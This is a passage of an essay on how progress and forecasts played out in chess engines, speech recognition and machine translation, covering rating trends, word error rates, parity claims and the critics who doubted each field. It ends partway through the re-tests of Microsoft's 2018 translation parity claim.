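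Ken Thompson, who built Belle, found a way to estimate how strong future chess machines would be before they were built. In 1982 he had versions of Belle play each other in 20-game matches, with one version searching one ply deeper than the other. Between 3 and 8 plies, each extra ply added 246 rating points on average, with no sign of diminishing returns. A year later, he and Joe Condon tested 4 to 9 plies in a larger tournament. The average gain fell to 217 points per ply, and the gains seemed to shrink from about 6 plies onwards.

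Heinz (2000), in *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess*, reviewed these experiments and five later ones and concluded that none had enough games to measure the differences. Thompson's lead of 246 points, for example, means an expected score of about 80%, but over 20 games the 95% range runs from roughly 63% to 98%, which corresponds to leads of about 90 points to more than 600. Heinz estimated that each match needed at least 1,000 games and then ran a total of 17,150, with the commercial program Fritz 6 playing itself at depths of 5 to 12 plies. As depth increased, the deeper version won less often and drew more often, while its share of losses stayed steady. This showed that deeper search had diminishing returns for Fritz 6, three years after Deep Blue had beaten the world champion.

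In the early 1980s, Thompson roughly estimated that a machine searching 12 or 13 plies could compete for the world title. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that did so, searched about 13, so his forecast of the required depth was very accurate.

Predicting when a machine would reach a given search depth also requires a forecast of computing speed. Belle searched 8 plies, and each further ply multiplied its work by about 5.5. Searching four or five plies deeper therefore required 900 to 5,000 times the speed, or 10 to 12 doublings. If speed doubled every 18 months, a machine starting from Belle's level in 1983 would have reached that depth between about 1998 and 2001. IBM reached it slightly earlier by using custom chess chips.

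The estimated rating gain per ply was a much worse guide. Ratings rose from about 2,200 at 8 plies to perhaps 2,850 at 13, or some 130 points per ply. That is little more than half of what the experiments with Belle had suggested, even though Deep Blue also judged positions better.

Experts still disagreed in 1990 about how far deeper search could take chess engines. Hans Berliner's team, which had built Hitech, concluded that deeper search without more chess knowledge would not produce a world champion "in any foreseeable time". Feng-hsiung Hsu's team, which had built Deep Thought and later built Deep Blue, projected a rating of 3,400 at 14 or 15 plies. Murray Campbell co-wrote both teams' papers. Regan judges that Deep Blue landed between the two projections. Hsu's team was right on the practical question of whether a machine could beat the champion. Asked in 1989 whether a computer would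 ever hold the title, Garry Kasparov, then the champion, replied "Ridiculous!", according to Chess History's *Chess and Computers*.

A straight-line forecast would have been quite accurate. A line through the Swedish figures for 1984 and 1995 rises by 61 points a year and reaches Kasparov's peak rating of 2,851 in late 2004. The top program passed that level in 2006. Someone drawing the line in 1995 would probably have picked a date about two years before the 2004 one, because the ratings on the Swedish list were then some 100 points too high.

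### 1997 or 2006?

Deep Blue beat Kasparov 3½–2½ in May 1997, but AI Impacts dates superhuman chess to 2006. The dates differ because they mark different thresholds. In 1997 a single purpose-built machine won a six-game match against one opponent and was then retired. In 2006 a program that anyone could run on a home computer was rated higher than any person had ever been.

Six games are weak evidence of who is stronger. By Heinz's formula, the standard error on Deep Blue's score of 58% is about 20 percentage points. To get more evidence from the match, Regan rated the moves themselves by how well they agreed with the choices of a later engine, Rybka 3. This method gives Deep Blue a rating of 2,850 in 1997, give or take 190 points, and a slightly higher 2,915 for the match it lost to Kasparov in 1996. The method favours players who resemble Rybka 3, so it may overrate a machine, but the ratings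 give no sign that Deep Blue suddenly became much better between the two matches.

The 2006 date for the crossing is also uncertain, because Rybka earned its 2,902 rating against other programs and little evidence connected those ratings to human ones. Until 2000, that evidence was 337 games that Swedish players had played against computers between 1987 and 1991. The testers then lowered the entire list by 100 points, after about 100 newer games suggested that it was too high. An error of that size would move the crossing by about two years.

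Match results give a third way to date the change:

| Year | Engine and opponent | Engine's score |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 | Deep Thought, Kasparov | 0–2 |
| 1996 | Deep Blue, Kasparov | 2–4 |
| 1997 | Deep Blue, Kasparov | 3½–2½ |
| 2002 | Deep Fritz, Vladimir Kramnik | 4–4 |
| 2003 | Deep Junior, Kasparov | 3–3 |
| 2003 | Fritz X3D, Kasparov | 2–2 |
| 2005 | Hydra, Michael Adams | 5½–½ |
| 2006 | Deep Fritz, Kramnik | 4–2 |

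In the autumn of 2003, the contest between engines and top players looked deadlocked. Sonas (2003), in *Man vs Machine*, doubted that computers would inevitably surpass the top players, and counted seven drawn matches in a row. The engines' results against people had improved by about 200 points between 1995–1997 and 1998–2000, but by only 62 points over the next three years. Against opponents rated 2,550 or more, they had not improved at all. Sonas thought that people were learning how to play against computers. An engine that sees 17 moves ahead has a big advantage over one that sees 15, but the two extra moves may help it much less against a person, who sees nowhere near that far.

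These were sensible reasons to distrust the Swedish list, but the list turned out to be the better guide. ChessBase's *Did Kramnik really play against the world's strongest program?* (2002) reported that the list rated Deep Fritz at 2,763 in October 2002, and a program of that strength could be expected to draw a match with a world champion. Two years after Sonas wrote, Adams, one of the strongest players in the world, managed only one draw in six games against Hydra. After Kramnik's defeat the following year, nobody staged another major match of this kind. When engines are gaining around 50 points a year on people, a run of drawn matches is to be expected as they overtake the best players.

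### Was the change sudden?

In the essay "Horses" (December 2025), AI researcher Andy Jones uses chess to show how steady progress can make machines suddenly equal to humans. Chess programs, Jones writes, gained 50 Elo points a year for forty years. In 2000 a grandmaster could expect to win 90% of games against a computer, but ten years later could expect to lose 90%. Jones compares this to steam and later engines, which improved steadily for two centuries with little effect on horses before most of the horses in the United States disappeared within a few decades.

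The figures are inconsistent. At Jones's own rate, the grandmaster's score would take 15 years to fall from 90% to 10%, and would still be 34% after ten years. The Swedish list rose faster between 2000 and 2010, by 620 points, partly because of the step in 2008. Even that rise would have left the grandmaster scoring 20%.

Grandmasters were also not winning 90% of their games against computers in 2000. The top program on the Swedish list had a rating of 2,607 at the end of that year. Against it, a player rated 2,500, the usual level for the grandmaster title, would have expected to score about 35%, and Kasparov, at 2,851, would have expected 80%. The contest was already close in actual games too, with Deep Junior scoring 4½ out of 9 against the elite field at Dortmund that summer. Jones's end point is more accurate, because by 2010 a player with Kasparov's peak rating would have expected to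 score about 10% against the leading program, and an ordinary grandmaster would have done worse.

A 2,500-rated grandmaster's expected score against the best program on the list fell from 89% in 1990 to 9% in 2006. The reversal that Jones describes happened, but over about sixteen years. About two thirds of the fall came before 2000, where Jones's account begins, and it was complete by 2006, four years before Jones's end date. A weaker version of the claim is still true, since the best players went from drawing matches against programs to losing them between 2003 and 2006. That would have seemed abrupt to anyone who followed only the headline matches, although the ratings did not accelerate.

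The replacement of horses is less similar to the chess case than it seems. Farmers and hauliers replaced horses once an engine did the same work for less, so the speed of the change depended on prices and each buyer's needs. No one had to choose between a grandmaster and a chess program. Chess engines overtook grandmasters without replacing them, and people still play and watch human chess.

### What did not follow

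In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that no chess program would ever be able to beat everyone. He thought that any program able to do so would in effect be a "program of general intelligence", and might get bored with chess and prefer to talk about poetry.

People who play brilliant chess use powers of abstraction that are good for much else, and Hofstadter naturally supposed that any brilliant player would need them. Ernest Davis, in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, described how thoroughly Deep Blue had refuted this. It produced extraordinarily good moves, but it could not learn, and it could not say whether a bishop on a black square would ever reach a white one, or even what checkmate was. Search had produced the same moves without the powers of abstraction that people also use for other things, such as poetry.

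Writing after Kasparov beat Deep Blue in their 1996 match, Davis still thought Hofstadter was right at a deeper level. Kasparov had won by stepping back from the game, working out where the machine was weak and steering towards those positions. A year later, that was no longer enough to beat it. Davis had allowed that this might happen, but maintained that a reasoner who can abstract would remain far more adaptable than one who can't. That was true of Deep Blue, but it gave no reason to expect people to keep winning at chess.

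Hofstadter later changed his mind about how close human-level machine intelligence was. In 2023 he said that it had once seemed hundreds of years away and now seemed likely to be surpassed very soon, which terrified him. He listed Deep Blue's victory among the events that had undermined his old view, along with Go programs, machine translation and the language models of the day. But Deep Blue's victory alone was poor evidence for his new view. If a machine can be world-class at chess without general intelligence, then beating the champion is not a sign that general intelligence is close. A language model that can translate, answer difficult questions and write verse is far more direct evidence.

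Long after the machine's victory in 1997, a person and an engine working together could still beat either one alone, according to Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*. Organisers in León, Spain, ran "advanced chess" events in which grandmasters consulted engines during play, until they stopped using computers in 2003 (ChessBase, 2003). In 2005, two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament open to any combination of people and machines. Kasparov later wrote that Hydra, which beat Adams decisively that same year, had been no match in that tournament for a strong player with a laptop.

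The engines of that period found almost every tactical trick, but people were often better at long-term plans, such as how to arrange the pawns. Deeper search gradually removed that advantage. In the late 1970s Ivan Bratko and Daniel Kopec compiled 24 test positions, half of them about strategy, and judged number 22 the hardest. A person would need judgement to solve it, but Regan found that Stockfish 8 settles on the right move once it has searched 26 plies, which takes less than 20 seconds on an eight-year-old PC.

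No single contest marks the end of the partnership between people and engines. In 2004, the question was still how much a person could add to the best engine available. By 2014, it was whether a grandmaster could make up the difference between an old engine and a new one. *Can A GM And Rybka Beat Stockfish?* describes a four-game match that tested this. The grandmaster had the help of the 2008 version of Rybka, which was rated about 240 points below the opponent, Stockfish 5, and would have been expected to score about 20% on its own. A person can now add very little to the best engines. In 39,000 recent games between top engines, 63% were drawn, even though Pohl picks openings that make draws less likely.

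## What did falling error rates in speech recognition change?

Speech recognition is the conversion of spoken words into text by computer. Unlike a chess program, which has one task and one obvious rival, it has many uses, from dialling a number to transcribing an interview, and each tolerates a different number of mistakes. Researchers have mostly tracked the field's progress with one metric, and a fall in that metric does not by itself show when any particular use became practical.

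### Errors and corrections

The metric is *word error rate* (WER), which compares a system's transcript with a reference transcript made by a careful person. Scorers count the words the system replaced with others (substitutions, S), the words it left out (deletions, D) and the words it added (insertions, I), and divide the total by the number of words spoken, N:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

Suppose someone says "I did not send the report to Ann" and the system writes "I did send the report to an end". It has dropped "not", replaced "Ann" with "an" and added "end". That is three errors in eight spoken words, an error rate of 37.5%. All three errors count equally, though only the missing "not" reverses the meaning.

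The error rate is also roughly the number of corrections a user must make per hundred words. Suppose a person types 40 words a minute, speaks four times as fast, and needs eight seconds to find and fix each mistake. Typing a hundred words would take them 2 minutes 30 seconds.

| Word error rate | Time to dictate and correct 100 words | Chance that a ten-word sentence has no errors |
|---|---|---|
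| 43% | 6 min 22 s | 0.4% |
| 20% | 3 min 18 s | 11% |
| 10% | 1 min 58 s | 35% |
| 5% | 1 min 18 s | 60% |
| 2% | 54 s | 82% |

Dictation starts to save time once the error rate falls below about 14%. Going from 80% of words right to 90% turns a loss of 48 seconds per hundred words into a saving of 32. The break-even error rate is 28% for someone who fixes a mistake in four seconds and 7% for someone who needs sixteen, so the same software becomes useful to them years apart. The last column, which assumes that errors occur independently, matters more for spoken commands, where one wrong word can make the whole request fail.

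### The Switchboard trend

The best-known test of conversational speech uses Switchboard, a collection of telephone calls that Texas Instruments recorded in 1990. According to *Many uses, many annotations for large speech corpora*, it contains 2,438 calls between 520 native speakers of American English. Saon, Kuo and colleagues reviewed twenty years of results on such calls in *The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (2015). The table adds IBM's 2017 result.

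| Year | System | Word error rate | Average yearly fall since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | IBM | 43% | |
| 2000 | Cambridge University | 19.3% | 15% |
| 2004 | IBM | 15.2% | 6% |
| 2015 | IBM | 8.0% | 6% |
| 2017 | IBM | 5.5% | 17% |

The 2004 recordings were harder than the 2000 ones. An IBM model had an error rate of 8.0% on the 2000 recordings and 11.0% on the 2004 ones. If the older systems had a similar gap between the two sets, progress from 2000 to 2004 was nearly as fast as in the 1990s, and the flat stretch came after 2004.

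A change to one component ended it. A recogniser measures the sound every ten milliseconds or so. Its acoustic model scores how well each slice fits each of several thousand speech sounds, its language model scores how likely the words are to follow one another, and a search finds the text with the best combined score. Until about 2010, the acoustic model was usually a mixture of bell curves. *Feature Engineering in Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks for Conversational Speech Transcription* (Seide, Li and colleagues, 2011) replaced the bell curves with a deep neural network, one with many layers, and kept the rest of the system. Trained on the same 309 hours of speech, the new system had an error rate of 16.1%, compared with 23.6% for the old one.

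A neural network's depth affected its error rate much more than its size did. A network with a single hidden layer had an error rate of 22.4%. Arranging the same number of parameters in seven layers lowered it to 17.1%, while making the single layer several times wider lowered it only to 22.1%. Someone who had only scaled up the shallow network would have concluded that neural networks could not improve much further.

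Yet the record error rate fell only slightly in 2011. Microsoft's best system of the older kind, which adapted to each speaker and had about seven times as much training data as the deep network, already scored 17.1%. With some adaptation of its own, the deep network reached 15.5%. Error rates had fallen by an average of about one percentage point a year between 2000 and 2004, so the gain of 1.6 points equalled less than two years of progress, and AI Impacts requires ten for a discontinuity. The new method mainly sped up progress afterwards. IBM reached 10.4%, then 8.0% in 2015.

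The plateau had persuaded some observers that the field was finished. In May 2010, Robert Fortner's essay *Rest in Peas* declared that the approach of the previous two decades "has hit a dead end". In a passage quoted in Coding Horror's *Whatever Happened to Voice Recognition?*, Fortner wrote that accuracy had topped out at 80% in 2001 and that more data or computing power had made no difference. The economics blog Econlib (2010) concluded from this that raw computing power is not enough to solve complex problems.

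Fortner had a reasonable case against the method then in use, though the 17.1% error rate of Microsoft's older system suggests that more data still helped. But Fortner mistook a slowdown in one method for a limit on the field. That method's replacement was already in development and appeared the following year.

### Parity with which people?

In May 2015, Saon and colleagues at IBM extrapolated the trend and expected machines to reach human accuracy on Switchboard "within the next decade". They took human accuracy to be an error rate of about 4%, and thought reaching it would probably require several orders of magnitude more training data. Seventeen months later, Microsoft announced that its system had reached human accuracy, using about the same 2,000 hours of speech that IBM had used.

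*Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2016) based its claim of human parity on a new measurement of human error. The old figure of 4% traced back to a "personal communication" that nobody could check. Microsoft already sent recordings to a commercial transcription firm every week, and one week it included the test calls without mentioning it. One person transcribed each recording and a second corrected the transcript. Their error rate was 5.9% on Switchboard, where strangers discuss a set topic, and 11.3% on CallHome, which consists of calls between friends and relatives.

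IBM then commissioned its own measurement of the human error rate. *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (Saon, Kurata and colleagues, 2017) reported the result alongside a better system. Three transcribers, chosen for the quality of their past work, listened to each recording three or four times, and a fourth checked their transcripts.

| | Switchboard | CallHome |
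|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's system, 2016 | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| IBM's system, 2017 | 5.5% | 10.3% |
| Microsoft's transcribers | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| IBM's three transcribers, before checking | 5.3–6.1% | 6.9–8.7% |
| IBM's three transcribers, after checking | 5.1–5.6% | 6.8–7.8% |

Microsoft's system beat its human transcribers on Switchboard by about 21 words in 21,400. The same system would have beaten one of IBM's three transcribers before their transcripts were checked, and none afterwards. IBM concluded that parity on Switchboard was within reach but "not achieved yet", and that on CallHome it was "a distant dream". Much of the disagreement over CallHome came from words that Microsoft's transcribers had left out, such as "I" and "and". Busy professionals may skip such words because the meaning is clear without them.

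Switchboard scores also overstated the machines' ability, because 36 of the 40 speakers in the test also appeared in the training data, some in as many as eight other conversations. CallHome had no such overlap, and the machines did much worse on it, while the error rate of IBM's human transcribers rose by only about two percentage points.

The date of parity therefore depends on the baseline. If the baseline is Microsoft's transcribers, the date is 2016. In 2017, Microsoft cut its error rate by about another 12%, to roughly 5.1%, which matched IBM's best transcriber. In 2022, the best published result under the official scoring was 4.3%, still short of the original 4% target. Microsoft softened its claim in a later version of its paper, which is titled *Toward Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* and describes the human benchmark as "commercial bulk transcription". Parity claims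 in machine translation led to similar disputes.

By then, errors in the reference transcripts mattered as much as errors in the systems' transcripts. For *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark* (2022), Faria, Janin and colleagues had a linguist correct the references. The usual preparation script had expanded every contraction, so a system that correctly wrote "I'm" could be scored against a reference that read "I am". With the corrections and some changes to the scoring rules, the error rate of the 4.3% system fell to 2.3%. Two good human transcription services had error rates of 4.3% and 4.8% on the same corrected references. The research system had an advantage because it received the calls already cut into utterances, but its lead of two percentage points is far more convincing than Microsoft's lead of 21 words.

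Even a corrected reference transcript is one person's judgement. Read speech can be checked against a script, but *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* (2025) points out that conversation has no objective record of what was said apart from what human listeners write down. As error rates approach the level at which careful listeners disagree, they gradually stop measuring which transcriber is better.

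### Pierce's argument

In 1969 John Pierce, an executive at Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company, published a letter called "Whither Speech Recognition?". Pierce argued that people understand speech by knowing roughly what a conversation is about and guessing the rest, rather than by making out each sound or word. Furui (2015), in *Whither Speech Recognition?*, retells one of the examples, in which native English speakers on a noisy train can follow talk that a foreigner with fluent English cannot. Pierce concluded that a general "phonetic typewriter" was "simply impossible" unless it had a native speaker's intelligence and knowledge of the language. Bell Labs stopped its speech recognition research and resumed it some years later.

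A draft reply in the SAILDART archive (1969), from the files of John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, concedes that transcribing speech often requires understanding it. But it adds that nobody yet knew how much spoken English a machine could transcribe from sound and grammar alone, and that a program taking commands could use the fact that only certain commands make sense.

Pierce was right that listeners depend on expectation, and speech recognizers also depend on predicting words. Language Log's *High-entropy speech recognition, automatic and otherwise* shows that with the same acoustic model, errors rise steadily as the words become harder to predict. Better prediction reduces errors. When Xiong and colleagues gave one of their networks a stronger language model, its Switchboard error rate fell from 8.6% to 6.6% on the same audio.

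Machines turned out not to need intelligence to form useful expectations about which words a speaker would say. For decades, language models were little more than counts of which words tend to follow which. Huang, Baker and Reddy recall in *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition* that in the early 1970s researchers thought they might need breakthroughs in artificial intelligence to use higher-level knowledge. Linguists and AI experts doubted that simple statistical models could stand in for that knowledge, but the models captured enough of it. *Implications of an Early Experiment in Speech Understanding* (1989), from Bell Labs, still described transcription as "arguably impossible" without some ability to understand the message. Pierce made much the same mistake as Hofstadter made about chess, by assuming that a machine would need the powers people use for the job.

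Pierce's claim could be defended on the grounds that it concerned a *general* typewriter, and that transcribing clear calls between strangers is a narrower task. This defence has some force, since noise and unfamiliar speech remained hard long after 2016, but it makes the claim much weaker than the one that helped to stop research at Bell Labs. Pierce also saw no economically sound use for the limited systems of the time, which could recognise small vocabularies with about 95% accuracy. According to another Bell Labs paper, *A Perspective on Speech Recognition* (1990), speech recognition had been useful for specific, well-designed applications since the late 1970s.

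### Which uses became practical, and when

Recognition of spoken digits came first. By 1990, companies could buy equipment that recognised digits from any speaker over the telephone. A ten-word vocabulary leaves little room for confusion, and the system can ask the caller to repeat a number.

Dictation followed in the late 1990s. In 1990, commercial systems could recognize several thousand words, but users had to train the system to their voice and pronounce each word separately. Soniox's *A brief history of speech recognition* dates Dragon NaturallySpeaking, which took continuous dictation, to 1997. Error rates on Switchboard were then somewhere between 43% and 19%, much too high for dictation to save time by the reckoning above. But dictation is easier to recognize, because people speak carefully, in a quiet room, to software trained on their voice. Price (1998), in *Speech Trends and Predictions,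 or Do We Need Text?*, wrote that even minor noise could severely degrade recognition, but that many applications were still possible.

Dictation software had to be fast enough to be useful. Huang, Baker and Reddy attribute Dragon's success less to lower error rates than to simpler algorithms that gave good results in real time on an ordinary desktop computer. Cost was also a barrier. In 1976, Reddy predicted that a system for connected speech could be built for $20,000 within ten years. It took longer, but smartphones eventually offered better speech recognition for free.

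Apple put its voice assistant, Siri, on the iPhone in 2011, just as deep networks were arriving. Assistants had to understand any speaker, but the requests were short and users could usually just repeat one that failed. Companies also built better language models from web searches, which supplied billions of examples a month of what people ask for. Google had started to caption YouTube videos automatically in 2009. Most of those videos would otherwise have had no captions, so even poor ones could help a casual viewer, though a deaf student who relies on captions to follow a lecture needs far better ones.

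Human transcribers faced serious competition later. In early 2022, Faria and colleagues sent the Switchboard test calls to four commercial recognition services and to human services at several prices. The best automatic service, Microsoft's, had an error rate of 4.5% and charged about 3 cents a minute. The best human service had an error rate of 4.3% and charged $2.75 a minute. The human transcripts also contained fewer wrong words, because people tended to leave out words they hadn't caught. Few buyers who wanted a searchable archive of clear calls would pay some eighty times as much for that difference, though a court might.

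Clear calls between Americans are an easy case, however. A year after Microsoft's announcement, Awni Hannun wrote in *Speech Recognition Is Not Solved* (2017) that the technology worked for "some people, most of the time". Hannun estimated that a good recogniser for American accents alone needed more than 5,000 hours of transcribed speech, an impractical amount to collect for every accent and dialect. Noise also reduced accuracy more for machines than for people, who can usually understand each other in a moving car. Switchboard avoids the problem of overlapping speech by recording the two callers on separate channels, whereas a single microphone in a meeting blends the voices of people talking over each other into one signal.

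*Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke et al., 2020) tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with Black and white Americans. The average error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers, a gap the paper traced mainly to the acoustic models. On Switchboard, errors fell by about 6% a year between 2000 and 2015. At that pace, going from 35% to 19% takes about ten years, so a use of speech recognition would have become practical for the Black speakers about a decade after it did for the white speakers.

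Difficult recordings cause similar delays. *Human and Automatic Speech Recognition Performance on German Oral History Interviews* (2022) reports that error rates on such interviews remained comparatively high because the recordings are poor and the speakers hesitate, laugh and cry. It also notes that the public sometimes mistook the human error rate on Switchboard for a general human error rate.

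Newer systems introduced a kind of mistake that barely affects the average error rate. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke et al., 2024) tested Whisper, an OpenAI recogniser that generates its transcript much as a language model generates text. In about 1% of the clips, Whisper produced whole phrases or sentences that nobody had spoken. This is an unexpected sequel to Pierce's letter, since a system that guesses well from context can also guess when there is nothing to hear. Older systems' mistakes often looked like nonsense, but an invented sentence can read naturally, so a user can find it only by listening to the recording again. For medical notes or police interviews, that checking could cancel most of the time saved.

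Speech recognition crossed many small use thresholds over some forty years, at dates that depended on the speaker, the recording and the consequences of a mistake. None of them coincided with the overtaking threshold that made headlines in 2016. The best evidence for a single threshold is the arrival of deep networks, which improved many uses at once. Seide and colleagues found that their network also cut errors by 22–28% on mobile calls, voicemail and teleconferences, none of which closely resembled its training data. But some uses were already closer to being practical than others, so improving them together did not make them all practical at the same time. Digit recognition and dictation were in commercial use before deep networks, cheap transcription of clear calls came after them, and oral history interviews were still difficult to transcribe in 2022.

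## When did machine translation become as good as human translation?

For general text in a few language pairs with plentiful data, the best systems overtook the professional translations they were compared with between 2019 and 2024. Microsoft claimed in 2018 that its system had reached human quality, but closer testing overturned that claim within months. As with speech recognition, the date depends partly on which people the machine has to match. Translation is also harder to score, because two correct translations of a sentence may share hardly any words, so evaluators can't simply count mistakes.

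### "The box was in the pen"

In 1952 Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an Israeli philosopher and linguist, was probably the only person working more than half-time on machine translation. By the end of 1958 the field had the equivalent of 200 to 250 full-time workers. Most research groups had hoped to make translation fully automatic without losing quality, but Bar-Hillel (1960) argued in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* that they never would.

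In the example, a boy called John looks for his toy box and finds it, and the next sentence reads "The box was in the pen". A pen can be a writing tool or an enclosure for small children. The argument has four steps:

1. A translator has to choose between the two senses, because the other language will almost certainly have a different word for each.
2. The surrounding words do not settle the choice. Readers make it by knowing that a toy box fits into a playpen and does not fit into a writing pen.
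3. A computer lacks this knowledge, and nobody could supply enough of it.
4. Such sentences turn up at least occasionally, so a machine will need a human editor if its output is to match a qualified translator's.

Colleagues usually objected to the third step and asked why engineers could not give the machine the missing facts. Bar-Hillel replied that this would require a "universal encyclopedia", which he called "surely utterly chimerical". He pointed out that someone who knows a room contains eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten and so on without end. People infer such facts when they need them, and he knew of no serious proposal for making a machine draw the same inferences in the same circumstances. Macklovitch (1995) also stressed that choosing the right meaning of "pen" requires reasoning about sizes as well as knowing them.

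*The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (1960), the survey to which Bar-Hillel attached this argument, calls fully automatic, high-quality translation unattainable "not only in the near future but altogether". But it qualifies this claim in its discussion of the group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where Bar-Hillel wrote that machines would never translate consistently well unless their programs enabled them to learn. Seven years earlier, in *Machine Translation* (1953), Bar-Hillel had written that full automation would require trillions of bits of storage, programs that learn, or some combination of the two. A language model with 175 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 2.8 trillion bits, all of them set by training. Bar-Hillel's conditional forecast of 1953, though little known, was much better than the famous claim that full automation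 was impossible.

The American government's advisers were more cautious. In 1964 the National Academy of Sciences set up a committee known as ALPAC under John Pierce of Bell Labs. Pierce (1965) defined machine translation as producing useful text without human translation or editing. By that standard, nobody had yet translated general scientific text by machine. After eight years of work, Georgetown University's project still needed editors to make its output useful. ALPAC published its report, *Language and Machines*, in 1966. About 150 people had worked on machine translation in the United States in 1958. By the time Nelson (1967) reported the committee's findings in *Science*, only a few American institutions still had projects.

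ALPAC was right that machine translation was not "in immediate prospect", since IBM's first statistical model came more than twenty years later. Bar-Hillel's claim went much further, and only part of it holds for current systems.

The second step is right that translation depends on knowledge of the world. Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues (2026) built the Last Translation Benchmark from examples that leading systems mistranslate, such as "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record". The usual Czech word for a nurse is feminine, but a reader knows that holders of a men's record are men. Google Translate, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol all chose the feminine word.

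The third step of Bar-Hillel's argument has failed because language models learned a good part of a universal encyclopedia by predicting text, without anyone having to write one. They still apply that knowledge unreliably, as the example of the nurses shows. Bar-Hillel's sentence is now a poor test because the models' training text includes many discussions of it.

The last step of Bar-Hillel's argument was weak even in 1960. He said he was comparing averages and granted that human translators make mistakes. A machine could therefore mistranslate some ambiguous words like "pen" and still match human translators on average if it made fewer mistakes elsewhere.

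### From rules to language models

Bar-Hillel's contemporaries wrote dictionaries and rules by hand. One Georgetown team sorted the Russian words in its chemical texts into some 300 classes of meaning. The phrase-based systems that later replaced such rules counted how often each short phrase matched each possible rendering in texts that people had already translated. They then looked for a combination that was both likely and natural-sounding. A neural system drops the phrase table. One part of the network turns the source sentence x into numbers, and another part produces the translation y a word at a time, each word depending on the source and on the words already written:

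P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | y₁, x) × P(y₃ | y₁, y₂, x) × …

A general language model also writes a translation one word at a time, but it has been trained on all kinds of text and can process a whole document at once.

Bar-Hillel had warned against letting a machine choose words by frequency. If 5% of the sentences were wrong but all of them read smoothly, he wrote, the result would be low quality "in a misleading and soothing disguise". Neural systems later raised this problem. Their clearest advantage over phrase-based systems was that their output read better, while gains in accuracy were less certain, so their mistakes became harder to spot.

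To track progress cheaply, researchers relied for years on BLEU, a score that measures how much of a machine's wording also appears in a human reference translation. Let p₁ be the share of the machine's words that occur in the reference, p₂ the share of its two-word sequences, and so on up to four. Then

BLEU = B × (p₁ p₂ p₃ p₄)^(1/4)

where B is a penalty for output shorter than the reference. Suppose the reference is "The ministers met in Paris on Tuesday morning". A translation that says "Thursday" instead of "Tuesday" matches 7 of 8 words, 5 of 7 pairs, 4 of 6 triples and 3 of 5 sequences of four, which gives a score of 71 out of 100. "On Tuesday morning, Paris hosted the ministers' talks" has the facts right and scores zero, because it shares no run of four words with the reference. Researchers average over thousands of sentences, which evens out such accidents while systems are poor.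 Near human quality, the remaining differences are mostly a matter of wording, and Hassan, Aue and colleagues (2018), in *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation*, considered comparison with a reference nearly useless.

Many newer metrics are neural networks trained to imitate human ratings. Some score a translation using only the source text, but others also use a reference translation, and errors in the reference can distort their scores. In *REBEAL*, Kim, Park and Kim (2026) kept the machine's translation fixed and put wrong names into the reference, such as Pablo Picasso in place of a lesser-known painter. Of the five reference-based metrics they tested, even the most robust scored the translation higher with the corrupted reference than with the correct one 23% of the time.

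These weaknesses make it hard to say whether quality rose smoothly from one method to the next. BLEU scores from different test sets are not comparable, and neither are human ratings from different evaluation campaigns, so machine translation has no equivalent of the Swedish chess list. Comparisons over shorter periods suggest a few years of fast progress after neural systems arrived, without one decisive leap. *Attaining the Unattainable?* (Toral, Castilho and colleagues, 2018) reports that automatic scores rose substantially within a few years of the first working neural systems, but that human judges did not always prefer these systems to the older kind.

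Microsoft also reached its parity claim through a series of small steps. Its basic neural system had a BLEU score of 24.2. Adding English sentences that a second system had translated back into Chinese to the training data raised the score to 25.6. Training the two directions of translation together raised it to 26.5, and a second pass over each draft raised it to 27.4. Choosing among the outputs of several such systems brought it to about 28.4, compared with 26.4 for the best entry in the previous year's public competition. Human judges scored the final system nearly seven points out of 100 higher than that entry, enough to match a professional translator on Microsoft's test.

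### Microsoft's claim and the re-tests

Hassan and colleagues considered a machine to have reached human parity if there was no statistically significant difference between judges' scores for its translations and their scores for human translations of the same text. They used Chinese news from the 2017 test set of WMT, an annual conference where research groups compare their translation systems. Bilingual crowd workers saw a Chinese sentence with one English translation and rated how well the English conveyed the meaning, from 0 to 100. The sentences came in random order, and each system received at least 1,827 ratings.

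| Translation | Average score |
|---|---|
| Microsoft's best system | 69.0 |
| Professional translation, made from scratch for the study | 68.5 |
| Google Translate output, corrected by people | 67.3 |
| Best system in the 2017 competition | 62.3 |
| Human translation supplied with the 2017 test set | 62.1 |
| Microsoft's public service, October 2017 | 56.0 |
| Google Translate, October 2017 | 54.1 |

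The half-point gap between the top two was not statistically significant, so Microsoft had reached parity by its own definition. By the same definition, the winner of the 2017 competition had reached parity a year earlier, when compared with the human translation that came with the test set. Microsoft had commissioned a new translation because it thought the original was poor.

The company also released its data, and two teams re-tested the claim that year. For *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018) hired professional translators to compare Microsoft's machine translation with the professional human one. Four raters chose the version that better expressed the meaning of the Chinese, and four others, who saw only the English, chose the one that read better. Each rater judged both single sentences and complete articles.

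| What the raters judged | Preferred the machine | No preference | Preferred the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, single sentences | 50% | 9% | 41% |
| Accuracy, whole articles | 37% | 11% | 52% |
| Quality of English, single sentences | 32% | 17% | 51% |
| Quality of English, whole articles | 22% | 29% | 50% |

The professionals agreed with Microsoft's crowd workers that there was no clear difference in the accuracy of single sentences, but they significantly preferred the human translation in the other three comparisons. Microsoft's system translated each sentence separately. In a six-sentence article about a new app, it gave the app three names: "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move". Each may be acceptable in isolation, but the human translator used one name throughout.

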